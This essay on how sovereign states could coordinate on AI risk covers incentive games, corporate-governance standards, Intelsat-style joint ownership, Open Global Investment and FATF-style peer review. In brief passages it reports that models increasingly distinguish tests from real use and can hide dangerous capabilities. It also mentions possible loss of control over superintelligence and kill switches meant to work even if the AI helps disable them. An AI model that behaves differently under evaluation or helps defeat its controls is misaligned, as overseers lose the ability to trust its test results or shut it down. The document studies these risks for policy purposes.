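# How sovereign states could govern AI risk together without a global authority

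## Why would independent states need to coordinate on AI risk, and what makes it hard?

International AI governance is the set of rules, standards and institutions through which states try to manage the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) together. These states are sovereign, meaning that no higher body can compel them to adopt or enforce a law without their consent. Each can regulate the AI companies on its own territory, but it cannot order its neighbour to do the same. Political scientists call this lack of a common government "anarchy". Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, argue that it leaves states unsure what others intend and whether anyone will enforce an agreement.

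States still cooperate on subjects from air traffic to disease control. An international regime is the set of rules, procedures and bodies through which they coordinate on one subject. *Structural causes and regime consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition, which also includes principles and norms and emphasizes shared expectations. A government that expects others to follow a rule has more reason to follow it too. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) began with the puzzle of why regimes exist in so many fields when realism, the school that treats conflict between states as normal, gives little reason to expect them.

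Many regimes rest on soft law, meaning agreed standards that are not legally binding but that governments expect one another to follow. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, treat the difference between hard and soft law as one of degree. The hardest law is precise and binding, and it delegates some authority to a third party such as a court. Law softens as the wording gets vaguer, the obligation weaker or the third party's role smaller, and states often prefer softer law. But they may not act on it. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter went on to work with the agency on the policy tools it proposed, and that the others faced no consequences. Other soft law has more force, such as the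 anti-money-laundering standards set and reviewed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body.

Peer review is the assessment of one state's laws and practice by experts from other states, against a shared standard. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, conducts dozens of these reviews a year. *Peer Review*, Pagani's study of the OECD's experience, describes the aim as helping the reviewed state improve its policy and meet its commitments. Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg find the method in fields including finance, the environment, security and human rights. Reviewers cannot order a state to change, so they depend on peer pressure.

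### Why one state's rules do not protect it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can pose risks to public safety. Building one takes a great deal of compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. The finished model is a digital file of learned numbers, called weights. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that running a model takes far less compute than creating it. Only a few companies can make a frontier model, but many more people could run a copy.

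A state with strict rules remains exposed in several ways. Its residents can reach a foreign model over the internet. Thieves, including foreign intelligence services, can copy the weights of a model that its own companies built, which fit on ordinary storage devices. Someone abroad can use AI to design a pathogen or chemical agent and release it anywhere, or to attack computers in another country. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that national regulation may fail to control the risks even inside the state that adopts it. The paper also cites estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continues, many more companies will be able to build capabilities that only a few can build today.

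The evidence for these dangers is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found growing evidence that malicious actors and groups associated with states use AI in real cyberattacks. For biological weapons, several companies added safeguards as a precaution to models they released in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on a broader range of risks, though their estimates are more speculative. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more if business continued as usual. The survey defined catastrophe fairly broadly, including a financial loss above $100 billion as well as a million deaths.

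Three incentive problems make it hard for states to adopt shared rules even when they face a shared danger, and each problem calls for a different remedy. In the tables below, each cell gives state A's payoff and then state B's. The numbers are invented to show the structure of each problem.

### Undercutting

Safety rules take money and time, and the state that imposes them bears most of that burden while much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that a developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone. Trager and colleagues extend this point to governments, which may loosen their rules to give their own firms an edge and so start a race to the bottom. Companies can add to the pressure by moving to a more lenient country, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and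 colleagues, 2025) calls "regulatory flight". AI companies already have staff, investors and customers in many countries (Greenspon, 2020, *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*), which should make moving easier.

Game theorists know this structure as the prisoner's dilemma.

| | B: strict rules | B: lax rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A: strict rules** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A: lax rules** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

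If B is strict, A gets 5 points from lax rules and 3 from strict ones. If B is lax, A gets 1 point from lax rules and none from strict ones. A does better with lax rules in either case, and so does B. Both therefore choose lax rules and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by being strict. A promise alone doesn't change this, because each state gains by breaking it.

Cooperation can be easier to sustain when states face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the two states choose every year, and each threatens to go lax permanently after the other's first breach. A state that breaks the rules then gets 5 points that year and 1 point each year afterwards, while keeping the rules earns 3 points every year. Keeping them is at least as good for any state that values a point next year at half a point now or more. But the threat works only if breaches are detected and a one-year lead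 does not decide the contest. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies these games to labour markets and AI, therefore treats lasting cooperation on AI as a hypothesis still to be tested.

A penalty can also help. Suppose a strict state closes its market to a lax state's products, which lowers the lax state's score by 3 points. Undercutting a strict partner then yields 2 points, less than the 3 from matching it. But two lax states still have no reason to change, since neither punishes the other. Trade penalties therefore work only once enough important markets are already strict. Closing a market also hurts the state that closes it, which the table does not include.

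The coordination problem is clearest in licensing, pre-release testing and legal liability for commercial models, where a state with lax rules gains commercially while much of the harm falls on people in other countries.

### Mutual assurance

In other cases, a state does not want to exploit its rival's restraint and fears only holding back alone. This is the stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a hare.

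| | B: holds back | B: races |
|---|---|---|
| **A: holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **A: races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 points by holding back and 2 by racing, so it holds back too. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it races. Either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other. A should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that B will hold back is greater than one in three. If joint restraint were worth 10 points instead of 4, any chance above one in nine would be enough.

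Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap* to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a race could provoke a pre-emptive attack by a rival, end in loss of control over the system, or concentrate so much power in the winning country that its democracy would not survive. Given those dangers, both sides should prefer joint restraint even to winning. Checks on compliance can then be far from perfect, because they need only make each side confident enough that the other will comply, and the confidence required falls as the shared danger grows.

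The argument depends on how much governments think winning alone is worth. If the 2 in the table were a 5, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI safety scenarios in game-theoretic form, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and reserves the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices. In its scenario on autonomous weapons, mutual limits leave both countries reasonably secure, but a country that secretly accelerates gains regional dominance. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a government that builds superintelligence despite a 10% chance of losing control of it, because it sees a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it abstains. An agreement that lowered the chance of the rival building one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

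Governments have to estimate these payoffs, and rivals may reach different estimates. A military race is most likely to be a stag hunt when the leaders involved believe it would end in catastrophe for everyone. If they expect to win safely and decisively, assurance that their rivals will hold back will not be enough to stop them.

### The weakest link

For some dangers, the least careful state sets the level of risk for all. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave the general rule that a community's protection in such cases equals the smallest contribution any member makes. Underprovision tends to be milder here than with ordinary public goods, because a member that contributes too little lowers its own protection along with everyone else's and so cannot free-ride on the others.

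That comfort assumes that every member can bear the burden of being careful. The next table drops that assumption. Each state gains 4 points of safety if both are careful, and none otherwise. Being careful takes 1 point from A, a rich state with expert regulators, and 5 points from B, which has neither money nor experts.

| | B: careful | B: careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A: careful** | 3, −1 | −1, 0 |
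| **A: careless** | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

B will be careless whatever A does, so A's own care is wasted. Punishing B would only make a poor state poorer, unless the penalty outweighed B's cost of taking care. It is cheaper for A to cover part of that cost. Any transfer between 1 and 3 points leaves both states better off than if both were careless. If care cost each state 1 point, the game would be another stag hunt and no transfer would be needed.

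Rich states do not always pay for joint efforts, even when the benefits far exceed the costs. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) examines a campaign whose global benefits exceeded its costs by more than 400 to 1. Some countries could not eliminate the disease without help, the money was hard to raise, and the effort very nearly failed. AI is harder in one respect, because a state that hosts careless AI companies may profit from them, whereas no country profited from smallpox. Undercutting and the weakest-link problem therefore reinforce each other.

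Stolen weights, AI-designed pathogens and cyberattacks are mainly "weakest-link" problems, because a single poorly guarded data centre or unregulated laboratory can supply attackers anywhere in the world. Safety research is a "best-shot" problem, because a method that makes models easier to control has to be discovered only once. Hirshleifer found that underprovision is worse in best-shot cases, since everyone can wait for someone else to succeed. Blomquist and colleagues suggest concentrating resources on safety research and sharing the results.

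### Four choices in designing a regime

Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries for how well they regulate AI. They sort the decisions a regime's founders must make into four areas.

Someone has to set the standards. National standards bodies can vote on them, as they do in the International Organization for Standardization, or an intergovernmental agency can write them and audit compliance, as happens in aviation and shipping. Most of the necessary AI expertise is in a small number of companies, so whoever writes the rules will need help from the firms they mean to restrain.

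Someone also has to monitor compliance, and the main choice is whether to monitor firms or governments. Auditors for the Forest Stewardship Council, a private certification scheme for timber, inspect firms, while the UN agencies for aviation and shipping audit governments. Auditing governments keeps foreign inspectors away from model weights and trade secrets, but it leaves the system dependent on national regulators who may be weak or biased.

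International rules need to reward compliance or penalise violations. Certified timber can sell for a higher price. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, can refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the interests of the great powers often diverge. States can also restrict access to their markets, as the United States can do by barring a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls below the international standard. Trager and colleagues favour this approach for AI and cite research that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

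Finally, states have to agree on who governs the institution. Private bodies tend to act faster, but intergovernmental ones have more legitimacy. Powerful states may stay out unless they get extra influence through weighted votes or guaranteed seats. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. But too much privilege gives other states a reason to distrust the rules.

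### Five tests

Trager and colleagues treat standards, monitoring and enforcement as the core of any regime. Membership is just as important, because one state with weak safeguards can endanger the rest. AI also changes quickly, so its rules must be updated at a pace that older regimes rarely needed. Any arrangement that states might copy for AI can therefore be judged on five points: its standards, monitoring, enforcement, membership and ability to adapt.

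- Common standards: do the participating states accept a minimum precise enough for an outsider to judge whether a law or a company meets it? All members of the G20 group of large economies endorse fairness in AI, yet Roberts and colleagues note that the European Union and China draw opposite conclusions from it about facial recognition.
- Detection of breaches: would other states learn of a violation, by a company or a government, in time to respond? Honest regulators can miss one too. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which can hide dangerous capabilities.
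- Enforcement: does a breach cost the violator more than it gains? In the undercutting table, a penalty on a state that undercuts a strict partner has to exceed 2 points.
- Participation by the states that matter: does the regime include every state that could defeat its purpose? For a race these are the few with leading companies and large amounts of compute. For stolen weights they may be almost anywhere, including poorer countries that, as Blomquist and colleagues warn, may see safety requirements as a brake on their development. Greenspon describes a trade-off between demanding rules and broad membership.
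- Speed: can the regime adopt, apply and revise its rules before new models make them obsolete? States have historically been slow to ratify the conventions of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, and Ho and colleagues expect any body that sets AI standards to struggle to keep up.

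## What can states borrow from corporate governance?

Corporate governance is the set of relationships and procedures through which a company's shareholders, board and managers direct it and check one another. Governments have coordinated their corporate governance rules since 1999 without a treaty. A group of governments also jointly owned a commercial satellite operator, Intelsat, and voted on its decisions as investors. With AI, states could either agree on how every developer must manage risk internally or buy into a developer and help run it.

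### Shared standards for company boards

The G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance are the leading international standard. The OECD first issued them in 1999 and last revised them in 2023. The 53 jurisdictions that adhere to them account for 95% of the value of the world's stock markets (OECD, 2023). The United States and China both sit on the committee that oversees the Principles.

The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023) contains the current principles, which cover shareholders' rights, disclosure, the duties of boards and companies' resilience to long-term risks. They are non-binding and describe outcomes that each government reaches through its own mix of laws, stock exchange rules and voluntary codes.

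Most national codes work by "comply or explain". A company must state publicly whether it follows each recommendation and explain why if it does not. For example, if a code recommends that different people serve as chair of the board and chief executive, a company may keep one person in both posts, but it has to defend that choice in public, and investors can decide whether they accept the defence. The OECD's *Corporate Governance Factbook* (2025) found this approach or a close variant in 83% of 52 jurisdictions. India and the United States instead rely on binding laws and exchange rules, China has a binding code, and six other jurisdictions mix binding and voluntary provisions. Malaysia's version of "comply or explain" is more demanding than most because a company that departs from the code must also describe an alternative practice that serves the same purpose.

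The World Bank assesses how well individual countries apply the Principles, and the OECD runs peer reviews that compare several countries on one theme. OECD (2025) sets out the procedure in its *Methodology for Assessing the Implementation of the G20/OECD Principles*. For each principle, the assessor answers a list of questions about the country's laws, the conduct of its companies and the record of its regulators and courts, then grades the principle as fully, broadly, partly or not implemented. A good law that nobody enforces does not earn the top grade. The OECD discourages assessors from combining the grades into one score or ranking countries. Assessment is voluntary, except for states that want to join the OECD.

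A poor assessment carries no penalty, so the pressure on governments is mainly financial. Investors charge less for capital when they trust the rules that protect them, and governments want their companies to have access to foreign savings. Institutions such as pension and mutual funds hold 47% of the world's listed shares, according to a summary of the Factbook (OECD, 2025). PEFA (2022), a programme that assesses public finances, notes that investors, rating agencies and central banks refer to the World Bank's reports. Stock exchanges can also make good governance a condition of listing.

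### How far practice has followed

Countries' written rules on corporate governance have converged. According to a presentation of the Factbook's findings (OECD, 2025), the share of jurisdictions that make boards responsible for risk management rose from 62% in 2014 to 92% in 2024, and the share with provisions for separating the posts of chair and chief executive rose from 44% to 76%. Governments have also written some newer recommendations directly into binding rules. Law or regulation now provides for companies to report on sustainability in 79% of jurisdictions, and 60% require an outside check on such reports.

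There is less evidence on what companies do in practice. Fremond and Capaul (2002) reviewed the World Bank's early country assessments in *The State of Corporate Governance*. *Key Findings from Country Assessments*, a later summary of that review, reports that no assessed country complied with the Principles in every respect, although all had carried out reforms or were doing so. Recent figures on women in company leadership also suggest that practice can lag behind the rules. Many jurisdictions have adopted quotas, targets or disclosure requirements, and women's share of board seats rose from 22% in 2019 to 29% in 2024. But only 10% of large listed companies had a woman chairing the board, up from 9% two years earlier.

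The share of jurisdictions that publish a national report on companies' compliance with corporate governance codes rose from 59% to 73% between 2014 and 2024. Even a good report needs careful reading, because a company can satisfy a comply-or-explain code without following a recommendation if it explains why.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the Principles. Investors and domestic politics may have pushed governments in the same direction, and so many large markets adhere to the Principles that few remain for comparison. The record supports the modest claim that soft law can accompany broad changes to national rules, including in rival states. It is much less clear how far soft law changes conduct inside companies.

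### What an AI version would ask of developers

States could write similar principles for companies that develop frontier AI, and each state could turn them into national rules. They could build on the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, which already has a reporting framework, and the Paris Declaration, which includes promises on companies' internal governance. They could also take much of the content from the OECD's text.

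The OECD expects a board to decide what kinds of risk the company will accept, and how much, and to oversee how managers handle them. An AI developer's board would have to do this for catastrophic risk. It could specify in writing which test results would make the company stop training a model or refuse to release it, and it could vote before each major release. Financial companies commonly need a risk committee, and AI developers could have one too. The OECD also wants directors to know the shortcomings of any complex risk model the company relies on. This advice also suits AI, because safety tests can miss dangerous capabilities.

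Boards depend heavily on what managers tell them. The OECD therefore suggests giving outside directors access to the chief risk officer and letting them take independent advice at the company's expense. It also considers it good practice for internal auditors to report to an independent committee of the board. An AI developer's chief risk officer could report to such a committee too, and a rule could stop the chief executive from dismissing the officer unilaterally. The OECD also favours contracts that let a company recover executives' pay after fraud. An AI code could extend these contracts to cover executives who release a model in breach of the board's limits.

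Disclosure would need more adaptation. Companies' sustainability reports, for example, must contain what a reasonable investor would consider important when buying shares or voting. An AI code would have to require what regulators and the public need to know, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, thefts of model weights and serious accidents. Some of these details would help attackers, so a company might give them to its regulator in confidence and publish a summary, and outside auditors could check both.

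Employees may notice a danger before the board does. The OECD recommends a confidential contact point for staff who want to report illegal or unethical behaviour, with legal protection against retaliation. For AI, employees should also be able to report to a regulator outside the company, since the board may have approved the practice that worries them.

Two features of the Principles would not transfer well to AI. The first is their focus on publicly traded companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the AI companies that were still private in June 2025. He explains that one reason for such companies to stay private is that disclosure rules might make them reveal sensitive information to competitors. An AI code would therefore have to cover any developer above a certain level of compute or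 capability, whoever owns it.

Comply or explain is also too weak for the most important duties. A company that candidly explained why it had not protected its model weights would satisfy the rule and still leave every other country exposed. States could make a short list of duties binding and keep comply or explain for the details, much as the mixed systems do. They would also have to revise their rules faster than the OECD revises its Principles. The OECD plans to report on the Principles five years after the 2023 revision and at least every ten years after that.

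### Whom do the rules protect?

A more basic objection is that corporate governance exists to protect people who put money into a company. Fremond and Capaul define it by the rights of outside equity investors and the fair return they should receive. Most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm own no shares in its developer and have no vote at its annual meeting.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and a planned model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would destroy the company and do $1 trillion of damage to everyone else. A safeguard would cut the chance to 0.1% and cost $2 billion. It would reduce the shareholders' expected loss by only 0.9% of $100 billion, or $0.9 billion, so a well-informed board that served only its shareholders would reject it. But it would also reduce the expected loss to outsiders by $9 billion, so society as a whole would gain $7.9 billion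 after paying for it. Limited liability makes this problem worse, because shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, however great the damage.

The same gap appears in a formula that Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use for the value of an AI investment:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here E(X) is the investor's expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. A cautious investor has a high λ and will avoid volatile projects. But if a project harms someone else and the investor never faces a lawsuit, a fine or a lost customer as a result, the harm changes neither E(X) nor σ(X), so even a very cautious investor can ignore it.

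The Principles partly meet the objection. They recommend that boards consider stakeholders, including employees, customers and affected communities. But boards still owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, and the OECD adds that directors cannot be expected to solve major social problems through their duties alone. It leaves that to sectoral policies that make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

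Tomei and colleagues look for ways to make the company bear those costs, through insurance, audits, procurement rules and investors' own checks. An insurer that must pay for AI accidents has a reason to charge careless developers more or refuse them cover, as insurers already do with companies that have poor cyber defences. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society. Insurance works least well for the largest disasters. In the example above, even if a court awarded full damages, victims could collect no more than the company and its insurers had.

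Another reply is that large funds own shares across the whole economy, so a disaster at one company would hurt their other holdings. This gives them some reason to want safeguards that a single company's owners would reject. But this reason applies only to harm that lowers share prices, and much of the harm from a pandemic would not lower them.

States would do better to change what the board must achieve, by setting a legal limit on catastrophic risk. Directors would then have to keep the company within that limit whether or not shareholders benefit. The OECD already expects boards to oversee compliance with laws on health, safety and the environment. Risk officers, disclosure and whistleblower channels would help a regulator learn whether the company is obeying the limit, but they cannot set it.

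The objection is also a reason to doubt that AI rules would spread as the Principles did. Investors reward countries with good corporate governance because it protects investors. They have much less reason to reward a country for protecting other people, and a country with lax AI rules might even attract more capital. The pressure to adopt AI rules would probably have to come from governments instead.

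### Intelsat and its voting rules

A government that owns part of an AI developer differs from an ordinary investor because it is responsible for citizens whom the company's products might harm. Intelsat (the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization) is the best-known case of governments sharing ownership of a commercially valuable technology. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, discusses it as a possible template for AI and covers its early history in detail.

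In 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to a global system of communications satellites, partly to win a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race. A 1962 law created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company whose shareholders were telephone carriers and the public. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. In 1964, the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that established Intelsat. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. In return, they received service, a share of the profits and access to the technology. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

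Votes followed each country's expected use of the system, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60% at the start and guaranteed it at least 50.5%, however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members were still deadlocked after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. The United States still needed votes from other members. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

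Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. American control then declined, as the founders had expected. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, gave every country one vote in a new assembly and ended COMSAT's management after a transition. The Soviet Union had set up a small rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, and national and regional systems followed. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001 under pressure from these competitors and from undersea cables.

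Forethought treats Intelsat as proof that a leading country will sometimes share control of an important technology it could build alone. The negotiations took only two years from the American law to the signed agreements, because few countries took part and they left the hardest questions for later. But the Americans had particular reasons to share. They needed other countries to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies, and they wanted goodwill in the developing world. Their armed forces also kept separate systems for their secrets. Above all, Intelsat did not have to prevent a disaster. A rival satellite network took some of its customers, whereas a rival AI project with poor safeguards could endanger everyone.

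### "Intelsat for AGI" and one vote

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. It describes the plan as a work in progress and says many details are probably wrong.

Nine countries would found the project. They are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't attack members and don't train frontier models without permission. Other countries,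 companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote. Any country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the models.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would include releasing a model, limiting the values its developers train into it and judging whether a country is in good standing. In the main proposal, these would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote.

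That omission matters. Suppose the United States wants to release a new model. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agree, but the other four founders object because they think the safety tests were too short. The plan doesn't settle whether the eight smaller founders have equal stakes or whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. This example assumes that each of the eight holds 1.875%, that the 10% does carry votes, and that none of the countries in good standing has decided yet. The result then depends on who bought the 23%.

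| | Countries bought the 23% | Companies bought the 23% |
|---|---|---|
| **Total votes** | 100 | 77 |
| **Votes needed (two-thirds)** | 66.7 | 51.3 |
| **Votes in favour** | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| **Result by votes alone** | 7.2 short | passes |
| **Founders in favour (6 of 9 needed)** | 5 | 5 |

If countries own the shares, the United States and its four allies need votes from some undecided governments to release the model. If companies own them, those shares aren't counted, and the United States alone has more than two-thirds of the remaining votes. The draft treaty would then let the United States release the model even if every other country objected. Under the main proposal, the release would fail because only five of the nine founders support it. Selling shares to companies therefore weakens the smaller countries unless the treaty includes the requirement for founders' support. The 1964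 rule avoided this problem by requiring a fixed share of votes in addition to the American ones.

Votes are of little use if the host country can take over the computers. Forethought proposes placing half the data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to "kill switches" that could shut the centres down. The project would also encrypt the model weights, if this is technically feasible, and divide them so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards would have to work even if a powerful government tried to disable them, possibly with the help of the AI they were meant to control.

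The United States would have some reasons to accept such limits. Other members would share the cost, contribute skilled staff and secure the supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold the equipment needed to make chips if the United States went ahead alone. Forethought concedes that many such threats look unlikely today but expects them to become more credible if governments believe AGI is close.

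Government ownership only partly answers the objection about outsiders. Member states would weigh harm to their own citizens, which a private fund might ignore. But the United States would take 52% of the profits and, with about 4% of the world's population, would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster that struck people everywhere equally. Countries in good standing would get free shares that entitle them to some of the profits but not to board seats. A government that expected large returns, or a military advantage, might vote for a risky release just as a private shareholder would.

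### Open Global Investment

Bostrom proposes a model called Open Global Investment, in which private companies would stay in charge of AI development and people, pension funds and governments in any country could buy shares in the leading ones. Even strategic rivals of the host country could invest, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% for any one country. The companies would strengthen their boards and internal oversight. The host government would regulate them as it regulates other businesses, and it would promise not to nationalise them or force foreign investors to sell.

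The main attraction is that most of the necessary law already exists. Courts and investors know how to deal with shares, whereas a new treaty organisation would take time to set up and would have no track record. Private investors could also supply the money, which might be more than many governments could afford. Bostrom argues that wealthy and influential shareholders would resist any attempt by the host government to seize the company, since they would lose their investments. Foreign governments with a stake might feel less need to race against the company or sabotage it.

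Bostrom also compares the fairness of the model with that of a nationalised American project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when a few people have everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. The coefficient for global share ownership is probably nearer 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures describe extreme inequality, and the comparison assumes that ownership of AI companies would resemble ownership of shares in general.

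A company can be widely owned but controlled by a few people. To illustrate how a company could separate profits from votes, Bostrom suggests classes of shares with one, ten or 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be spread widely, but the people who now control AI companies would have an obvious reason to keep the shares with the most votes for themselves.

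Intelsat for AGI has some advantages over Bostrom's model for countries other than the host. A project owned by governments may seem more legitimate than a foreign corporation. Its treaty could also exempt members' profits from American tax, while an ordinary American company would pay most of its tax to the United States. Bostrom's model has the advantages of speed and familiarity, since it is closer to how the industry already works. But that familiarity also limits what it can achieve for safety. Foreign shareholders would gain some votes on company policy, but the host government would still regulate the company, and investors would still want a return.

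### Would banning rivals create a central authority?

Neither form of ownership prevents other countries from building their own models. Bostrom thinks China, for example, might continue its own projects even if it had invested heavily in American companies, because the United States could still restrict exports of the most capable AI. Intelsat also lost its near-monopoly to competitors after just over a decade.

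Forethought would therefore add a ban. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval, and they would have to accept oversight of any training above that level. Non-members would have to observe the same limit to remain in good standing, and those that lost this status could not trade AI-related products with members. The ban is meant to give the project enough of a lead to slow down when a model looks dangerous, without fearing that a rival will overtake it.

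Such a project would leave states legally sovereign, since each would choose whether to join or keep to the limit. But for countries subject to it but outside the founding group, it would be a central authority in most practical respects, run by a small group of governments. These countries would have to obey a rule they had almost no part in making or lose access to a technology on which their economies could depend. The project would also license the most advanced research, own the results and judge who had broken the rules, and few international bodies combine so many powers.

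Forethought defends the plan by arguing that the realistic alternatives may be worse. A purely American project would concentrate power in one government, while private competition could leave no time for safety work. It also argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single country, because each member will demand protection against the others. It still lists concentration of power among its main doubts about the plan, along with slow and poor decision-making.

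Bostrom treats the ban and ownership as separate issues. Several companies could compete under Open Global Investment with no central authority, but the pressure to race would remain. Alternatively, the United States could license a single company, press other countries to close their own projects and use its influence over the chip industry against those that refused. Foreign shareholders could then vote in the company but not on the policy that gave it a monopoly. In 2025, Bostrom considered it a remote prospect that the United States, China and other leading countries would all close their domestic projects in favour of a joint one. If they ever became willing to do so, they might also be able to agree on limits without joint ownership.

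## How do states enforce anti-money-laundering rules on one another without a treaty?

Money laundering disguises the proceeds of crime so that criminals can spend or invest them. As with AI safety, investors have little reason to press for strict rules, because drug traffickers and corrupt officials mostly harm other people. Governments also face undercutting and the weakest-link problem. A financial centre with lax checks can earn fees from criminals, and dirty money that enters the banking system there can arrive elsewhere as an ordinary transfer.

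Since 1989, governments have worked together against money laundering mainly through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). United Nations treaties require states to make laundering a crime, but FATF has no founding treaty, no court and no power to fine governments. Its standards are not legally binding, but governments have rewritten their criminal codes and company laws to meet them.

### A small club with a worldwide reach

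The G7 group of large industrial democracies created FATF at its Paris summit in July 1989. FATF began with 16 members and published its first set of 40 Recommendations the next year. Governments added terrorist financing to its work after the September 2001 attacks, and later the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

FATF now has 40 members, made up of 38 countries and territories, including the United States, China and India, plus the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council (FATF, 2026). Nine regional bodies extend the system to most other countries, and their members promise to follow the same Recommendations and accept the same kind of evaluation. The whole network covers more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2025), most of which have no seat in FATF, the body that writes the standards.

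The Recommendations set out what governments' laws and agencies must achieve. Banks have to check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious transactions to a national financial intelligence unit. Lawyers, estate agents and casinos have similar duties. The authorities must also be able to identify a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, because criminals often hide behind shell companies, which have no real business.

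### How a mutual evaluation works

FATF's peer reviews, called mutual evaluations, start with a self-assessment. Months before the assessors visit, the government sends them its laws and regulations, along with evidence of results such as prosecutions and confiscations. The assessors are usually officials from other countries with experience in law, financial supervision and policing, and staff from FATF or a regional body support them. During the visit, the assessors spend two or three weeks interviewing ministries, police, banks and other businesses.

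The team gives two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, it judges whether the country has the laws and powers that each of the 40 Recommendations requires, and rates the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each one. Because a country can copy a model law and never use it, the team also rates effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether the authorities prosecute launderers and confiscate their money.

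The country comments on a draft, outside reviewers check it, and delegates from all member governments debate the disputed ratings at a plenary meeting. They adopt the report by consensus, without a formal vote. FATF publishes it after a final check that assessors have treated countries consistently.

Depending on their ratings, most countries go into one of two follow-up tracks and report back on their progress. Countries with poor enough results get an observation period, normally a year, to fix the worst problems. If a country makes too little progress, FATF agrees an action plan with its government and puts the country on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list. The most serious cases go on the "call for action" list, or black list.

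| Status | What the country does | What FATF asks of other states |
|---|---|---|
| Regular follow-up | Reports on progress | Nothing |
| Enhanced follow-up | Reports more intensively | Nothing |
| Grey list | Carries out an action plan with deadlines | Consider the listing when they assess risk |
| Black list | Fixes serious deficiencies | Check transactions more closely and, in the worst cases, apply countermeasures |

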